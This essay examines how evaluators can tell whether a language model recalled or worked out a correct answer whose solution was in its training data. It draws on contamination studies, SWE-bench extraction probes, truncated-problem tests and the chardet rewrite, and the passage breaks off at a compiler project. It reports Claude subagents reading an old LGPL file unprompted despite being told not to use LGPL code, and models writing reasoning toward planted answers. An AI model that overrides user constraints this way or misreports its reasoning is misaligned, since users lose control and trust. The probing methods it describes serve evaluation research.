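# Did the model recall the answer or work it out? Judging correct answers when the model was trained on the solution

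## What exposure to the answer does and does not show

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on trillions of tokens of existing text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. Much of that text comes from the web, which includes exam papers with their answer keys and competition problems with worked solutions. Evaluators test models on the same kinds of problems, so a model often correctly answers a problem whose solution was in its training data. The correct answer alone does not show whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out.

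Training encourages models both to recall answers and to work them out. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, points out that the training objective rewards a model for fitting the text it has seen but does not specify what it should do with anything else. A model that could only recite its training text would do very well by that measure. Yet the models that reproduce training passages word for word also solve tasks for which they had few or no examples, and users want both abilities.

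*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies the mixture in a setting simple enough to analyze exactly. A fixed rule generates most of the training labels, and the rest are random. A learner can infer the rule but can only memorize the random labels, and it isn't told which labels are which. With enough spare parameters, one network can apply the rule to new inputs and still return the memorized labels. Addition is a rule in this sense, and the name of France's capital is a fact. English past tenses involve both, since "jumped" follows a rule but "went" has to be memorized.

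These learners are far simpler than a language model, but work on language models suggests a similar conclusion. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the internal connections used for memorization and for general skill in models that had memorized noisy examples, and found that the connections for general skill appeared to be a subset of those for memorization. An evaluator should therefore not expect to find memorized answers and reasoning in separate parts of a model.

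### Exposure, contamination and memorization

*Exposure* means that a solution, or a close version of it, was in the model's training data. *Contamination* means that test problems or their solutions were in the training data, and evaluators usually describe it as a fault in a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. *Memorization* means that the model's weights store specific training text or answers, beyond what general skill would predict. *Retrieval* means producing an answer by reproducing a stored solution or answer, and *derivation* means computing it in steps from the problem as stated. In the cases discussed here, we know that the model was exposed to the solution, but we don't know how it reached its answer.

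A model can be exposed to a solution without memorizing it well enough to change its answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed near that of models that had seen none, but at about 100 copies it jumped to the ceiling. Even with a single copy, almost every model predicted the text of the solutions better than the researchers estimated uncontaminated training could with any amount of computing. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the thresholds of 10 and 100 can't be applied to leading systems. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) distinguishes more generally between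 exposure status (whether the item was in the data) and exposure consequence (whether it changed what the model does).

The phrase "beyond what general skill would predict" needs some care. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power 100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that later produces those digits may have stored them, or it may be able to do the arithmetic. Their definition subtracts the arithmetic:

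memorization of x = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here x is the training text, θ̂ is the trained model, and θ is a reference model that stands for general skill. H is the number of bits needed to write x down with the help of whatever follows the bar. A text to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, and when both models are available, the higher of their two probabilities is used. As an invented example, if the reference model gives the 31 digits a probability of 1/8 and the trained model gives them 1/2, the digits take 3 bits with the reference model alone and 1 bit with both, so the trained model has memorized 2 bits. The result depends heavily on the reference model. If it is poor at arithmetic, the trained model's ordinary skill at arithmetic would count as memorization, which is why Morris and colleagues prefer a larger reference model trained on much more data.

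They also argue that producing a text doesn't prove a model had stored it. A clever enough prompt can make a model produce almost any string, and a model can give the sum of two numbers without ever having seen that sum.

### Three things a model may recall

A model may recall the *text* of a solution. The clearest cases of recalled text come from outside mathematics. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two whole books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most attempts on other books and models recovered part of a first chapter, after which the output often diverged from the original.

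The model may instead recall the *bare answer*, without a solution. *Reveree* (2026) tested this with capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver takes a program apart to find a hidden string called the flag. Models saw each challenge's description but not the program, which made it nearly impossible to work out the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 still produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a public collection. It produced at least four consecutive characters of the flag for 25.9%, but this is weaker evidence of recall because a good guess from the description could do the same. On a second collection, NYU-CTF, no model produced an exact flag.

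A model that fails to recite a published solution may still have stored the answer. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization, where the model reproduces the exact words, from factual memorization, where it reproduces the content in other words, and observes that models very often learn facts from documents they cannot recite. The stored material also need not match any one document. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes research in which models assembled a memory from many partly overlapping passages.

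Finally, a model may recall a *method* and use it to work out the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which of 5 million training documents had most influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical ones. The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were present elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for those questions tended to demonstrate the procedure, for instance with a formula or code for calculating a slope.

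A model that learned how to calculate slopes from its training data, and then calculates one from the numbers it is given, is deriving the answer, even though it relies on its training data as a student relies on a textbook. Recall is harder to distinguish from derivation when a method fits only one problem. If the whole difficulty of a proof lies in one unusual construction, a model that recalls the construction and fills in the routine steps has recalled most of what made the problem hard.

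*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes memorization, comprehension and reasoning. It defines memorization as nearly word-exact reproduction, which typically survives only small changes of wording. Comprehension is learned association that survives paraphrase. For example, a model asked where Sammy should go to find people can pick "populated areas" because it has learned to associate the words. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which the choice of the next step and the decision to stop both depend on the results of earlier steps.

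In dataset contamination, the training data included the test items themselves, which can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memorization. In task contamination, the training data included many similar items. A model that has seen three school arithmetic problems may have to reason through a fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next one because the pattern is familiar.

These categories match retrieval and derivation only loosely. A stored answer that a model can give however the question is worded is closer to what they call comprehension than to what they call memorization, but the model is still retrieving it. Multiplying two-digit numbers by a fixed routine is derivation, even though it involves no search in their sense. Their central complaint about benchmarks holds under either set of terms: accuracy does not identify the process, because quite different processes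 can produce the same correct answer.

### Capacity and route

Suppose a student has memorized that 17 × 24 = 408 and can also multiply. Asked for 17 × 24, the student writes 408. *Capacity* is what the student can do, and *route* is how the student got this answer. A new question, 17 × 26, tests capacity. If the student writes 442, that is good evidence that the student can multiply, but it doesn't show whether the student multiplied the first time. Similarly, proof that the student recalled 408 wouldn't show that the student can't multiply.

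Asking for the working is of limited help, because the student can write 340 + 68 = 408 with the answer already in mind. Language models do something similar. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, trained open models of roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters to associate multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer, and the models sometimes wrote out reasoning that arrived at the planted answer. Misleading hints in the written reasoning and planted memories could each shift the final choice, and did so more often when they pointed to the same answer, which suggests that reasoning and recall can both contribute to an answer. Nwadike and colleagues, who favour judging models by their written steps, accept that the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes with it.

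Whether an evaluator needs to know what the model can do or how it reached a given answer depends on the evaluator's purpose. Someone choosing a model to do next year's accounts needs to know whether it can do them. Someone who cites one proof as evidence that a model can find proofs is claiming that the model worked that proof out rather than recalled it.

Forensic scientists similarly distinguish between where a trace came from and what somebody did. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, warns experts not to confuse the two. Glass on a jacket may come from a particular window even if the wearer did not break it. Likewise, a solution may be stored in a model's weights even if the model did not use it to produce its answer.

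### Weighing evidence for retrieval

The same field weighs evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable an observation is under two rival hypotheses. Here it is the probability of the observation if the model retrieved its answer, divided by the probability if the model derived it. Multiplying the starting odds of retrieval by this ratio gives the new odds. *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) explains why both probabilities are needed. Calling glass fragments "consistent with" a suspect's having broken a window is unhelpful until someone asks how probable those fragments would be if the suspect had not broken it. A correct answer is likewise consistent with both retrieval and derivation.

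An evaluator who learns that the solution was in the training data should raise the starting odds that the model retrieved it, because a model cannot retrieve a solution that its training never supplied. Suppose, hypothetically, that all of the answers a model retrieves and half of the answers it derives are to problems whose solutions were in its training data. Exposure is then twice as probable if the model retrieved the answer as if it derived it, so learning of the exposure doubles the odds of retrieval.

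When we know from the outset that the solution was in the training data, that fact is equally certain whether the model retrieved its answer or derived it. Exposure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which Champod and colleagues call neutral. People can still disagree about the starting odds. Some would treat exposure as retrieval until someone disproves it, and copyright courts face a related question about access, the opportunity to have seen an earlier work. But only an observation that is more probable under one hypothesis than the other can change those odds.

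One such observation comes from changing the problem so that its correct answer changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) argues that a model that relies on memory should tend to keep giving the original answer after a small edit to the problem's meaning, while a model that reasons should adapt. For the student, we would ask for 17 × 26 and see whether the answer is still 408.

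Suppose a model that retrieved its original answer repeats that answer to the changed problem 60% of the time, and a model that derived it does so 5% of the time, through carelessness or a misreading. These rates and the even starting odds in the table are invented.

| Observation | Probability if retrieved | Probability if derived | Likelihood ratio | Odds of retrieval, starting from 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
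| The solution was in the training data (already certain) | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| The model repeats the old answer | 60% | 5% | 12 | 12 to 1 |
| The model does not repeat it | 40% | 95% | about 0.42 | about 0.42 to 1 |

Starting from even odds, one repetition moves the odds of retrieval to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. The absence of a repetition favours derivation much more weakly, at about 2.4 to 1. The starting odds still matter, because an evaluator who began at 1 to 9 against retrieval would reach only 4 to 3 in its favour after the same repetition. Treating the ratio of 12 as if it were itself the odds of retrieval is the mistake that the Forensic Science Regulator calls the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. A second repetition multiplies the odds by 12 again only if it is independent of the first, so a repetition from rerunning the same prompt doesn't qualify.

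The conclusion then depends on where the 60% and the 5% come from. Champod and colleagues allow an expert to draw on surveys, controlled experiments or, failing those, experience, provided the expert states the basis and does not present a guess as a measurement. For language models, the obvious experiment is to observe models already known to have recalled the answer or worked it out, and researchers usually have to build such models.

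### What different evaluators can see

Most outside evaluators see only a model's outputs. They can send prompts, change problems and count answers. For example, *From Small to Large* (2026) showed models only the answer choices from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the question. A close reconstruction suggests that the model has seen the question, though it may also have inferred the question from distinctive choices. A failed reconstruction does not prove that the question was new to the model. The paper calls the test a proxy and says that no direct measure of memorization exists without knowledge of the training data.

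An evaluator with the *weights* can run the model and record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. They can also look for signs of a stored answer, disable components, or train the model further and see what changes. Developers of many leading systems do not share weights or activations, as Nwadike and colleagues note, so outsiders can do this mainly on open models. The weights also do not include a list of the training data.

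An evaluator who has the training data can search it for the test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a suite of French and English models, used an index of training corpora to look up questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and treated the number of matches as a rough sign of contamination. For models with closed data, Gaperon's developers could not tell whether a given source had been included. Exact search also misses paraphrases and translations, as Singh observes, and a match shows that exposure occurred but not what effect it had.

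Ruis and colleagues had both the training data and the weights, since several of them worked at Cohere, the company that made the models. Even they ranked only a sample of the training documents, because ranking all of them for one question would have taken about as much computing as the original training. The most direct experiment is to retrain the model without the solution and give it the problem again. Few evaluators can afford that, and a correct answer would show only that the retrained model can solve the problem without having seen the solution. The original model might still have retrieved its answer.

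## The view that exposure should count as retrieval until disproved

An evaluator who knows that a solution was in the training data still has to decide what to assume at first about a model's correct answer. One view is that the answer should count as recalled until someone shows that the model derived it, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever claims it did. The arguments for this view concern who holds the evidence and how readily models store solutions.

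### Mossel's argument about hidden evidence

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) contrasts the view that language models reason from published work to new knowledge with the view that they reproduce and recombine other people's work, often without credit, which in science amounts to plagiarism. The same lemma can be taken as evidence for either view, depending on whether somebody can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Mossel concludes that claims of reasoning are unscientific by Karl Popper's standard, because no observation could refute them.

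Mossel describes four pitfalls in reports of AI discoveries. Readers can't check that a finding is new, because the training data is private and even a search of it could miss an earlier version that was worded differently or written in another language. Developers keep updating their models, so the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. Reports generally omit the conversation with the model and any summaries it carried over from earlier chats, so nobody can tell how much of the idea came from the user. They also tend to omit failed attempts, and they don't establish what the same researchers could have done without the model.

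Mossel wants four things made public before a discovery counts as scientifically valid: the exact training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model's architecture and weights, and the complete log of prompts and responses. Mossel considers the log the easiest to control for, since researchers can run their own experiments, and the data perhaps the most important. None of the major commercial models comes with its training data, though Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception because IBM has released their data, training procedure and weights.

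Some of Mossel's examples are weaker than the argument. Standard search methods could find some of the matrix-multiplication algorithms that DeepMind reported from its AlphaTensor system in 2022. Chemists found that many of the 2.2 million crystals reported from another system, GNoME, were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. Both findings weaken a claim of discovery, but neither shows that a system copied an answer from its training data.

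Mossel says only that current reporting makes it impossible to decide whether a model reasoned or plagiarized, which is a weaker claim than presuming retrieval. Hidden data also makes a claim of retrieval hard to refute, because a search that finds nothing may have missed the source. Presuming retrieval still requires a rule about who loses when evidence is missing, like the burden of proof in court. One reason to put the burden on those who claim derivation is that they, or the developer, often hold the transcripts and the data. Another is that a mistaken claim of derivation takes credit from whoever found the solution first. This can happen in the cases Mossel describes, where a model reports finding no earlier source and the user then announces the result as new. A mistaken presumption of retrieval, though, withholds credit from the model and the people using it.

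When exposure is already certain, searching the data has done its work, and the weights, the training code and the log matter more.

### Stored solutions to programming tasks

The presumption would have little appeal if models rarely stored solutions. Some of the best-known evidence that models store them comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports in public Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and its change must pass tests it can't see. The human programmer's fix, called the gold patch, is public. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, warned that evaluations of this kind may overstate what models can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

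OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour and that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in 4.1.

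OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three other models on every task. GPT-5 had access to the gold patch and the tests, and over 15 turns it could vary its prompts and even write the opening words of the other model's reply. One judge model rated how much new detail the replies contained, a second checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much, and staff reviewed the strong cases they published.

- *GPT-5.2* received a task number, a proposal to play a "memory game" and part of a bug report's title, about a database query that shouldn't happen when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the two lines that the fix had added, which return early if the username or the password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another label. There they could turn away valid users.
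- *Claude Opus 4.5* received a task number from the astronomy library Astropy and a description of the behaviour that the fix had stopped. Asked to quote the code concerned, it gave the file, the method, a comment and the four lines beneath it, all word for word. The fix consisted of deleting that passage. Since the passage had been in Astropy's public code until then, Claude may have been remembering the library and not the fix.
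- *Gemini 3 Flash* received only a task number and a request for the exact text. It returned a close version of the report's title and the complete fix, a small change to two patterns for valid usernames, with the correct line numbers.

OpenAI published these as examples and did not say how many tasks each model could recite. It also ran the same probes on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where recall was rarer and no model produced a complete gold patch. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a count for SWE-bench Verified. Human experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and checked its answers for details that the prompts had not supplied. For every model they tested, they found clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and recall of specific patch or test content on more than 18%.

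### Completing truncated problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorized problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, by giving them only part of each question. One prompt read only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, completed the question word for word with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, an open model of similar size, made up a different question.

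Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematical version of Qwen, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest for 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set, the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problems exactly, and Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly, including those from two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest.

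| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | 65.8% | 54.6% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 56.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (100) | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The two AIME sets are the closest comparison, because they come from the same contest a year apart and the 2025 problems are newer than the Qwen model. Given 80% of the text, Qwen still completed 5 of the 30 problems from 2025, so the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess. Given 60%, it completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

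The visible text of a truncated problem usually doesn't determine an answer, so a model that answers correctly has probably recalled something, but it may have recalled only the rest of the question and then solved it. In the example, 2^24 is a perfect nth power exactly when n divides 24, so a model that recalled the question could count the divisors. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that Qwen had stored many of the questions, and weaker evidence that it had stored the answers. Wu and colleagues note that Qwen's continuations contained coherent worked solutions, which may have come from training data, though a capable model might write such solutions without having memorized them.

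Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers, but other researchers had found that even random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues reproduced this effect with Qwen but not with Llama. They then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady gains. They conclude that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. However, the arithmetic problems differed from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Their answers were often long decimals, so the researchers gave partial credit for near misses. New competition problems would have made a closer comparison.

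### Memorized text and predictable text

Models can recall texts much longer than a patch or an exam question, as the books recovered in *Extracting books from production language models* show. Tso (2026) raised that result in *Re: LLM based rewrites*, part of a discussion that touched on an AI rewrite of the software library chardet. When a model produces a long and distinctive training text, the text must be encoded in its weights because "there is nowhere else it could be," according to a passage quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

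Shorter or more ordinary text needs more caution, because a model may predict it without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) start with a deliberately absurd test, which puts a training passage in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. A capable model will do so, but it will repeat a passage it has never seen just as well. They find the same flaw in a serious method, which searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a target sentence and counts success if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method works on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take, but also on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. Success with this method therefore doesn't show that Llama memorized Gretzky's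 line, though it may well have.

Cooper and colleagues therefore require a matched baseline. The evaluator collects passages that resemble the suspected training text in source, format and length but that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries from after the training cutoff. The same procedure then scores both sets, for instance by the probability that the model gives to the true continuation. For a suspected passage s and N unseen passages:

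p(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

The evaluator claims memorization only if p(s) is no higher than a false-positive rate fixed in advance. With 999 unseen passages, a suspected passage that outscores them all gets p = 0.001. The false-positive rate holds only if the unseen passages are comparable to the suspected one. If they are harder to predict for reasons other than being unseen, the test will find memorization where there is none.

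The baseline makes a large difference for short passages. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it was trained on. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of them, against a baseline of 1.84% for unseen passages. About a quarter of the apparent memorization could therefore be ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

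By this standard, OpenAI's examples differ in strength. OpenAI didn't publish results from the same probes on bugs fixed after the models were trained. That comparison would matter for GPT-5.2, because half of the check it wrote follows almost directly from the hint about a missing username. It would matter much less for Gemini 3 Flash, because a task number alone gives a model almost nothing to predict from. Anthropic uses a rough version of the baseline in its checks. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability of memorization, discounting overlap that a competent solver would produce anyway.

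A low score doesn't rule out memorization, because another prompt might bring the passage out. But the evidence suggests that models memorize some texts and not others. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. By their threshold, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* likewise found that the largest models it tested had not memorized most books. An evaluator who presumes retrieval from exposure alone would treat both novels alike.

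### Being able to recite a solution and using it

The main objection to this presumption is that a model that can recite a solution when pushed may not have used it to solve the problem. In its probes, OpenAI asked models directly for what they remembered, whereas a model working on a task is normally given a bug report and some code, with no instruction to remember anything.

Chen and colleagues tested how much familiarity mattered while models solved the tasks. They disguised each project by rewording the bug report, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting code near the bug, without changing what the program did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. DeepSeek-v4-Flash dropped from 72.8% to 66.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%. The largest drop was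 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. In one Django task, the model took 217 actions instead of 37 but arrived at the same patch. For the two models whose actions were analyzed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code.

Most of the models' successes therefore remained after the bugs were disguised, and much of the benefit of familiarity came from knowing where to look. We would expect this if the models could usually work out the fix. But the disguise preserves the bug's logic, so a model could still have recognized the bug under its new names and recalled the fix.

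The disguise may also have made the tasks harder for reasons unrelated to memory. To check, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This is reassuring, but the numbers are small. On the older tasks, the disguise reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would have been only four or five tasks, which random variation could have offset.

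Defenders of the presumption can answer with the `edit_only` case, which shows that a model can use recall in an ordinary solution without being asked to remember anything. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter name that the tests required and the bug report left out. OpenAI also found evidence that models are more likely to pass such underspecified tasks when they have seen them in training. In the `edit_only` case, though, recall supplied a name, and GPT-5.2 still had to write code that worked.

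Defenders of the presumption also need to say what would disprove it. Neither a failure to recite the solution nor success on new problems would settle how the model reached its earlier answer. Publishing Mossel's four items would allow further experiments, but those might not settle it either. If no obtainable evidence could overturn the presumption, it would have the same fault that Mossel finds in claims of reasoning. The presumption is easier to defend as a rule that anyone who publicly claims a model derived a known solution must supply the evidence. Until they do, others may decline to believe the claim, which is different from concluding that the model retrieved its answer.

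### The cost of applying the presumption to everything

How many answers the presumption covers depends on what counts as the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", items that may share no wording with a test problem but from which a model could learn enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces programming-contest problems. They searched only 1% of the data from the main phase of training, so the true share for CodeForces is probably higher. Semantic duplicates are also hard to filter out, since no single standard method removed more than 6.5% of them.

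One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is a different program that does the same thing. If the presumption covers such duplicates, every correct answer on MBPP counts as retrieved, even one that any competent programmer would write unaided. A model that solved nine exercises in ten would get no more credit for derivation than one that solved three in ten. The same would be true of much of the routine work people want from models, since the web has many solutions to common problems.

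Limiting the presumption to exact copies would avoid this, but it would miss reworded solutions, which a model can also recall. It would still cover many test problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, in one of Olmo 3's training sets.

Exposure to an equivalent problem may also have less effect than the presumption implies. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on semantic duplicates of half of MBPP, its accuracy rose by 2 percentage points on that half and by 7 points on the other half. The model can't have made the larger gain by recalling answers from the added data, because that data contained no duplicates of those problems.

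A narrower presumption would have fewer drawbacks. An evaluator could start with high odds of retrieval when the solution is long and distinctive and the model can recite it well above a matched baseline, and much lower odds when most competent solvers would write the same few lines.

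## The view that the output should be judged, not the exposure

The opposing view is that an evaluator should judge what the model produced, regardless of what it saw in training. If the answer has little in common with the known solution, or works where that solution would fail, the model can't simply have reproduced what it saw. Two software projects from early 2026 are the strongest cases for this view. In both, Claude wrote a large program, and the programs it might have copied were almost certainly in its training data.

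### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is a Python library that guesses the character encoding of text, such as UTF-8 or Shift-JIS. Programmers download it more than 130 million times a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting Mozilla's detector to Python and released it under the LGPL, which requires modified versions of a library to keep the same licence. That requirement kept chardet out of Python's standard library. Dan Blanchard, the maintainer since 2012, wanted to remove that obstacle and make the library faster. Blanchard had Claude write a replacement in five days and released it in March 2026 as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

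Pilgrim objected that it was irrelevant to call the new version a complete rewrite, because the maintainers "had ample exposure to the originally licensed code" (quoted in Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). Blanchard conceded the exposure in his reply (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*). Engineers who want to avoid such disputes use a clean room, in which one team reads the original program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new code. Blanchard had not kept that separation, but he argued that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code, and that the independence of the result can be measured directly.

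In a later account, Blanchard accepts that the chardet source was in Claude's training data and reports how much of it Claude could describe without looking anything up. The old library runs many detectors, called probers, side by side, and some of them check bytes with a state machine. Claude explained that one table sorts each byte into a class and a second table gives the next state. It traced two bytes through several of these machines and showed why they cannot be UTF-8 but form a Chinese character in another encoding.

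Claude also made mistakes. It got the hierarchy of probers wrong, left several of them out, and gave the wrong formula for confidence in UTF-8. It called three intermediate states ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE, but chardet uses plain numbers for them. The invented names suggest that Claude remembered how the machine works and made up the labels. Claude may have stored more than this test showed, since Blanchard asked for a description of the architecture and did not try to extract the code with repeated prompts, as OpenAI did with bug fixes.

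Claude encountered the old code in training, and the transcripts show that it also read several old files during the project, although Blanchard had told it not to use LGPL code and had started from an empty repository. At Blanchard's request, it consulted files that dealt with encodings, languages and the preparation of training data, all largely or entirely his own work. In the most serious case, subagents, which are extra instances of Claude that handle parts of a task, read without being asked all 567 or so lines of `universaldetector.py`, which contains the old system for running the probers. Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier. According to Blanchard, Claude never opened the files containing the old probers, state machines or frequency tables. If so, the core of the old library could have reached the new one only through Claude's training or through Blanchard.

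### How similar the new code is to the old

Blanchard measured the similarity with JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programs. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) explains that JPlag turns each program into a sequence of syntactic tokens, discarding layout, comments and variable names. JPlag then looks for runs of tokens that occur in both programs and reports the share of tokens that those runs cover. Renaming every variable in a copied program therefore doesn't lower the score. Blanchard also used Copydetect, which compares fingerprints computed from short stretches of code.

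| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0.00% |

The second row shows how the average can mislead. Version 6.0.0 kept the detection code of 5.2.0 unchanged, but Blanchard had added so much other material that the average similarity fell to 3.30%. The maximum similarity, which is the larger of the two programs' shares of matched tokens, was still 80.05%. For version 7.0.0, the relevant figure is therefore the maximum of 1.30% rather than the average of 0.04%.

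That 1.30% comes from three matches totaling 47 tokens, and Blanchard prints all three. One pairs two blocks of import statements that import different things, and another pairs two routine set-ups of a command-line tool. The third pairs a list of language codes with a series of variable assignments, and the two share only their syntax. Copydetect found slightly more, including a similar way of counting null bytes and a similar table of equivalent encodings.

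Blanchard's other test used `git blame`, a command that shows who last changed each line of a program. Version 6.0.0 had 1,207 lines from Pilgrim, and version 7.0.0 had none, even with the setting that searches hardest for copied lines. This adds little to the JPlag result, because a reworded line counts as a new one. Git also attributes all 3,931 lines of the new version to Blanchard, although he did not write them by hand.

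The change of design is better evidence. Each of the old probers kept a running confidence score, and the program chose the encoding with the highest one. Version 7.0.0 passes the text through 12 stages in turn, each of which either settles the encoding or narrows the list of candidates. The old code checked multi-byte encodings with its own state machines, whereas the new code tries to decode the text with Python and checks whether that fails. Blanchard says version 7 is almost 50 times as fast as version 6. According to a reader of Corbet's article who summarized the release notes, accuracy on the project's test files rose from 88.2% to 98.1%. A model that had only reproduced the old program would have reproduced its speed and mistakes too.

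Blanchard has an obvious interest here, having written the account, chosen the tests and defended the new licence. But the transcripts and matching passages are public, so critics can check them. According to a Fedora mailing list discussion that Beasley (2026) began, Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, looked into the case and was not persuaded that the new version of the software was a copy or derivative of the old one.

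### Anthropic's C compiler

The second project was larger and had much less human direction. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The work cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

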